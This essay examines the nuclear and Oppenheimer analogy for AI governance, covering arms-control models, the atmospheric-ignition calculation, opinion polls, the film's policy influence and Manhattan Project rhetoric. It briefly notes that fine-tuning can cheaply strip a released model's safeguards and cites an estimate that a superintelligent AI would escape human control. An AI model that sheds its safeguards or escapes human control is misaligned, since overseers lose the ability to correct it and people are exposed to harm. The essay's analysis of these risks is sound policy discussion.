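OpenAI's proposal of May 2023 was modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civil nuclear material to military use. In June, Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) rejected the agency as a model for AI because the technologies are so different.

Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can watch for those two activities. AI has no similar division between peaceful and dangerous work, because the system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They add that reactors and centrifuges are hard to move unnoticed, while anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it. Users can then cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning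 it (training it a little further on new data).

Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, though some officials in Washington still refused to believe it. Training a large AI model leaves no radioactive trace. Lambert, in *AI researchers' challenges*, adds that the computing looks much like ordinary internet processing, which makes it extremely hard for a laboratory to prove that it is not doing something.

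Supporters of nuclear-style control have a good argument when it comes to training, because few countries can make the chips it requires. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can restrict these chips much as they restrict the means of making bomb fuel. But anyone relying on chip controls has to recognize that a model is dangerous and catch it before release.

In 2025 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, and he answered by recommending an international institution for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). The article calls the nuclear framework "conceptually flawed" for a general-purpose technology and warns that it would raise false hopes of stopping models from spreading. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*,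 a Finnish briefing paper, argues that the history of arms control is still useful as a warning about unrestrained competition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) also values the analogy for its cautionary lessons and for making radical proposals easier to discuss.

These positions are closer than they look. Klyman and Piliero want the United States and China to share safety technology, as the Americans shared the coded locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. They also suggest that countries could warn one another of large training runs, on the model of a Cold War agreement about dangerous manoeuvres at sea. But they reject non-proliferation, the attempt to keep the technology itself from others.

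### Atmospheric ignition

The film's central image of danger comes from a real calculation. An atomic bomb heats the air around it, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to repeat the process, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicist Edward Teller raised this possibility in the summer of 1942, in a small group Oppenheimer had gathered at Berkeley. In Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalls that Oppenheimer went to tell Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe worked on the problem, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and quickly convinced Teller. Emil Konopinski later did a more careful calculation at Los Alamos.

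In a 1946 report, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared how fast the reactions would add energy to the air with how fast the hot air would radiate it away. The fire could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Where they did not know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger, and the losses were still greater. At 11 billion degrees the gains were only a thousandth of the losses, while real bombs briefly reach tens of millions of degrees, according to *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020). The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at a little over 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Reaching that temperature would have required bombs far bigger than any then planned, and a further loss of energy to light would have stopped the reaction anyway. They still asked for more work, because the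 argument was complicated and there was little experimental evidence.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.) Bethe replied in the 1970s that Buck had misunderstood Compton, that there had never been any such probability, and that ignition was "simply impossible".

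Nolan exaggerates the physicists' doubt about whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but he did not invent it. The film keeps the fear alive almost until the Trinity test. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Oppenheimer’ is a great movie, but it commits these historical blunders* points out that Bethe had ruled it out in 1942. The film also has Oppenheimer consult Einstein instead of Compton. Nolan explained that Einstein is the one people know, according to the Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer*. Griffith objects that the subject was outside Einstein's expertise and that telling him would have been a serious breach of security. Nolan told BAFTA that the scientists "could not completely eliminate the possibility" before they pressed the button. Bethe, however, remembered worrying at Trinity only that the bomb would fizzle. But Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at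 Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew.

People who worry about AI like this episode because scientists stopped to check whether their work would kill everyone. They could check because they knew which reaction to fear and which physical laws governed it, and even pessimistic numbers gave a reassuring answer. Nobody can do this for AI. No known quantity corresponds to heat loss, and the most pessimistic assumptions about a future system's abilities and aims lead to catastrophe. The result would also depend on what people did with the system. Barak complains that surveys of experts' opinions have replaced analysis and give a false impression of precision.

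Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to attempt the calculation anyway. In May 2025 he asked them to work out a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). His own estimate was 90%. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would have the political will to set common safety rules. It is reasonable to ask companies to show their reasoning instead of saying they feel good about it. But the name is unfortunate, because the physicists got their assurance from comparing energy gains with losses, and Bethe rejected the probability associated with Compton. A Compton constant for AI would be only as reliable as its assumptions, which for now are guesses about systems that do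 not exist.

### Whether the comparison sells AI

Some critics thought the comparison was a kind of advertising. Vice's *The People Building AI with ‘Existential Risk’ Are Really Not Getting ‘Oppenheimer’* argued in July 2023 that the people who run AI companies benefit greatly if investors, politicians and generals believe that AI is as momentous as nuclear weapons. It mocked a graph in Karp's essay that set the explosive power of bombs beside the number of parameters in AI models (the adjustable values a model learns in training). The graph matched 50,000 kilotons of explosive with ten trillion parameters. The mockery was fair because explosive power measures what a bomb does, while the number of parameters measures only a model's size.

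Matthews had heard the charge that the warnings were advertising. One person compared them to a man boasting that his hot rod is dangerously fast. Matthews found the charge far-fetched, because people such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had worried about uncontrollable AI for years and had joined the field partly for that reason. He said they might be mistaken, but he did not think they were insincere. Other people who gave warnings had no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google before he signed the extinction statement, and Yoshua Bengio was a university researcher. The warnings were therefore not only marketing, though companies may still benefit from them, since a sincere warning can also impress a customer.

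The charge was more persuasive in 2023 because AI looked much weaker than the bomb. Vice called ChatGPT a "word calculator" that seemed to be getting worse. Omaar wrote that what AI could do was "still very limited" and that talk of existential risk was "entirely speculative". That description of AI's abilities is now plainly wrong. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which used a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model to refute two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. The next month Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), though the centre said the attacks were faster and cheaper rather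 than new in kind.

None of this proves that AI could end the human race, so Omaar's remark about existential risk has held up better than the one about ability. People now disagree about what companies will be able to build next. Several Anthropic employees warned that AI might kill billions of people within a few years. Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligent AI.

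## What surveys and government records show about the film's influence

Most Americans were already worried about AI two months before *Oppenheimer* opened. Ipsos polled 4,415 adults for the news agency Reuters between 9 and 15 May 2023, and 61% agreed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023). The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* reports that 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. About 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters agreed, compared with about 60% of Joe Biden's. Ipsos asked only whether AI could threaten civilisation, so people who thought the danger was remote could still agree.

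In surveys before the film, most Americans agreed that AI belonged on a list with nuclear war, but few thought it was the most likely cause of human extinction. Earlier in 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause. Nuclear war got 42%, a pandemic 8% and AI 4%, the lowest of the five threats listed. More people expected AI to do good than harm, by 48% to 31%. On 2 and 3 June, Rethink Priorities showed people the extinction statement word for word, and 59% agreed with it while 26% disagreed. Over a third of those who disagreed said other priorities were more important, and many of them mentioned climate change.

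The poll closest to the release ended on the day the film opened, so almost none of the respondents can have seen it. YouGov questioned 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July for the AI Policy Institute, a new think tank that campaigns for oversight of AI. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72% wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Three in four Democrats and Republicans alike believed that AI could eventually threaten human existence. Axios also reported that 86% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, though the institute put the figure at 83%.

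Results like these depend heavily on wording. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared American surveys up to September 2023. One of them, by the firm Public First, also let people choose to keep AI development at about its current pace. That was the most popular answer, at 39%, and only 33% wanted to slow down. The gap between 33% and 72% is larger than any effect one could reasonably expect from a film.

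### After the release

From 31 July to 6 August, starting ten days after the film's release, Pew Research Center asked 11,201 adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 38% in December 2022. Another 10% were more excited than concerned, and 36% felt both equally.

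The two surveys can't show whether the film contributed to this 14-point rise, because too much else happened between them. The December survey came weeks after the release of ChatGPT. By August Americans had also heard about GPT-4, the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, the extinction statement and the Hollywood strikes. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose by seven points over the same period. Pew Research Center also asked about daily life rather than extinction. Privacy was one of the biggest worries, and 53% thought AI did more to hurt than to help keep personal information private.

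A rough calculation shows that the film can have had little direct effect on public opinion. A week after Pew finished its survey, the film had taken $264 million in North America, or 24 million tickets at about $11 each. That is fewer than one ticket for every ten American adults, and some of those tickets went to Canadians, teenagers and people who saw it twice. Even if the film had made every viewer more concerned than excited about AI, the national figure would have risen by only about six points. Publicity could have reached many more people, but coverage of Nolan's remarks was a small part of that year's news about AI.

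The concern also lasted. When Pew asked the question again in June 2025, 50% were still more concerned than excited.

The AI Policy Institute commissioned another poll, of 1,118 voters, for 2 to 6 September 2023, when most of the film's American audience had already seen it. But comparing this poll with the July one has the same problem as comparing Pew's two surveys. To isolate the film's effect, a researcher would have to know which respondents had seen it.

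### Studies of viewers and of comparisons

No published study appears to have tested whether watching *Oppenheimer* changed anyone's opinion of AI. The closest is a study by Etienne and colleagues, who asked Italian viewers about nuclear weapons. They used two Ipsos surveys of different people, 1,003 in April 2023 and 1,095 in September, after the film had opened in Italy. Of the September respondents, 214 had seen it. These viewers were younger, better educated and more often male than the rest, so the researchers used statistical adjustments to compare them with similar people who had not seen the film.

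Viewers were more supportive of nuclear arms control negotiations, by 4% to 8% on a seven-point scale. The film did not reliably change views on removing American nuclear weapons from Italy or on the spread or use of nuclear weapons. Even the arms control result is uncertain. Etienne and colleagues ran their before-and-after comparison in 90 ways, and the effect was statistically significant in 51. A modest unmeasured difference between viewers and non-viewers could also explain the effect.

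If the film barely changed opinion on nuclear weapons, its subject, it probably had even less effect on opinion on AI, which it never mentions. The Italian results also suggest that surveying cinema-goers about AI would be a poor way to measure that effect, because the Italian audience was young. In Pew's survey, 42% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 61% of those aged 65 and over. If the American audience was also young, viewers would have seemed less concerned about AI than other people regardless of the film's effect.

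An experiment avoids this problem because researchers randomly assign what people see. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave a national sample of Americans different short texts and pictures about AI. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing AIs from films had no effect by themselves, though pictures did change the effect of the texts. The Pandora's box text is fairly close to Nolan's worry about releasing a technology without thinking, so the bomb comparison might well affect opinion when stated explicitly, but the experiment did not test a nuclear comparison.

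A researcher could still test the film's influence by experiment. One group would watch *Oppenheimer* and another would watch an unrelated film of similar length. Half of each group would then read an article comparing AI with the bomb, and the other half would read one comparing it with electricity. Everyone would answer the same questions about AI beforehand, straight afterwards and a month later. To detect a five-point difference reliably, the researcher would need roughly 1,600 people in each group, which is expensive when the treatment lasts three hours. Testing the articles alone would be much cheaper, because they would fit into an online survey like the one on military AI that Ipsos ran in January 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), with 9,000 people in nine countries. The paper examines, among other things, whether people judge military AI much as they judge chatbots and other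 everyday AI. This is relevant to the bomb comparison because someone who thinks of AI weapons as an extension of chatbots may not think of Hiroshima.

### The White House and Congress in the summer of 2023

The White House was working on the companies' voluntary commitments at least six weeks before the film opened. On 9 June, Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reported that Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, had said in a podcast interview that the companies were "stepping forward with commitments" that the administration would announce "relatively shortly". Wired had not yet published Nolan's long interview about AI.

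On 20 June officials again said that they were trying to secure commitments, MeriTalk reported, and PBS reported that senior staff were meeting on AI two or three times a week. In San Francisco that day, Biden (2023) recalled in *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* that he and Vice President Kamala Harris had called in the heads of the leading AI companies in May. By the time an official briefed reporters on 20 July, the administration had also consulted foreign governments, including those of Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. The administration could not have arranged all this in response to a film that opened the next day, so the shared date was a coincidence.

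Biden saw *Oppenheimer* at a public screening on 1 August. Asked afterwards how he had liked it, he said, "It was compelling," according to pool reports kept by the American Presidency Project (2023). The companies had already made their promises by then, but Biden did not sign his executive order on AI until 30 October, so the film could in principle have influenced the order.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told reporters that he and Biden had watched a different film, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Fortune (2023) quotes Reed as saying that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned", the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. Reed was joking about a president who was already worried, and Biden had also seen fake pictures of himself and heard how software could clone a voice from three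 seconds of speech. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner used the story to warn that it is easy to make too much of such anecdotes. The evidence for *Oppenheimer* is weaker still, because no aide is on record as linking it to Biden's executive order on AI.

A few members of Congress used the film. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts met Oppenheimer's biographer Kai Bird and announced that Bird had endorsed his bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons. Markey saw the start of an AI arms race like the nuclear one, and said that Oppenheimer had "created a monster he ultimately could not contain", according to Roll Call's *‘Oppenheimer’ sparks nuclear debate. Will Congress join in?* (2023). Bird said in a statement quoted by Fox News that humans "must always maintain sole control over nuclear weapons". Markey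 had already introduced the bill in April, but the film gave him publicity for it, which he hoped would help while the Senate finished its annual defence bill.

Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted the film to help people it leaves out. He was campaigning to extend compensation to uranium miners and to families who had lived downwind of the Trinity test, and he worried that the excitement about the film had not drawn much attention to them. When Chuck Todd asked Nolan at the New York panel what members of Congress should learn from the film, Nolan said they should not let their fear of nuclear weapons fade in calmer times, Roll Call reported. He also objected to talk of "tactical" nuclear weapons as if some sizes were acceptable.

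The clearest official comparison came at a Senate hearing on AI on 25 July, four days after the film's release. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell wrote in his testimony that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Richard Blumenthal, the senator in the chair, replied that people had repeatedly done things others thought impossible. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he cited the moon landing and the Manhattan Project under Oppenheimer, "who now has become a boldface term in popular print". He concluded that "we know how to do big things" and that controlling AI was another of them.

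Blumenthal was evidently thinking of the film's publicity, but he took encouragement from Oppenheimer's story, which Nolan had presented as a warning. His proposals did not depend on the film. He wanted licences for high-risk AI development, independent testing and limits on AI in nuclear warfare, and he complained that the promises of 21 July were "unspecific and unenforceable". Several weeks before the film opened, he and Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill to let people sue AI companies. Bengio proposed that several secure laboratories in different places, under international oversight, work on defences against rogue AI, an arrangement quite unlike Los Alamos.

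### The Manhattan Project as a model to copy

American officials have since used the Manhattan Project much as Blumenthal did, as proof of what a government can achieve. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. It wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI and data-centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give them priority for supplies.

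Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang argued against this plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They thought China would notice such a project and might sabotage it rather than wait to lose. Groves hid his factories from Germany, but nobody can hide a data centre large enough for this work from satellites.

During 2025 the Department of Energy, which runs Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised that the United States would win. This slogan about a race is open to the same objection as Karp's appeal to Einstein's letter. On 24 November Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directed the department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into a platform for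 AI-assisted science. That is a sensible use of the laboratories, but the mission has many goals rather than the Manhattan Project's one, and a president cannot fund it by order. Oppenheimer made a similar point in 1953 about the growth of atomic work, in a passage Roll Call quotes: "If the Congress had appropriated no money, it would not have occurred."

Neither the commission's recommendation nor Trump's order mentions Nolan's film. Both cite the Manhattan Project for its talent and scale, as Sam Altman did in 2015.

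In February 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic raised the question of who controls AI, which the slogan leaves out. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide how the military operates, which is a reasonable worry, since voters cannot remove a chief executive. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a human. In 1945 Szilard and his colleagues could only petition the government, because they had no contract to withhold.
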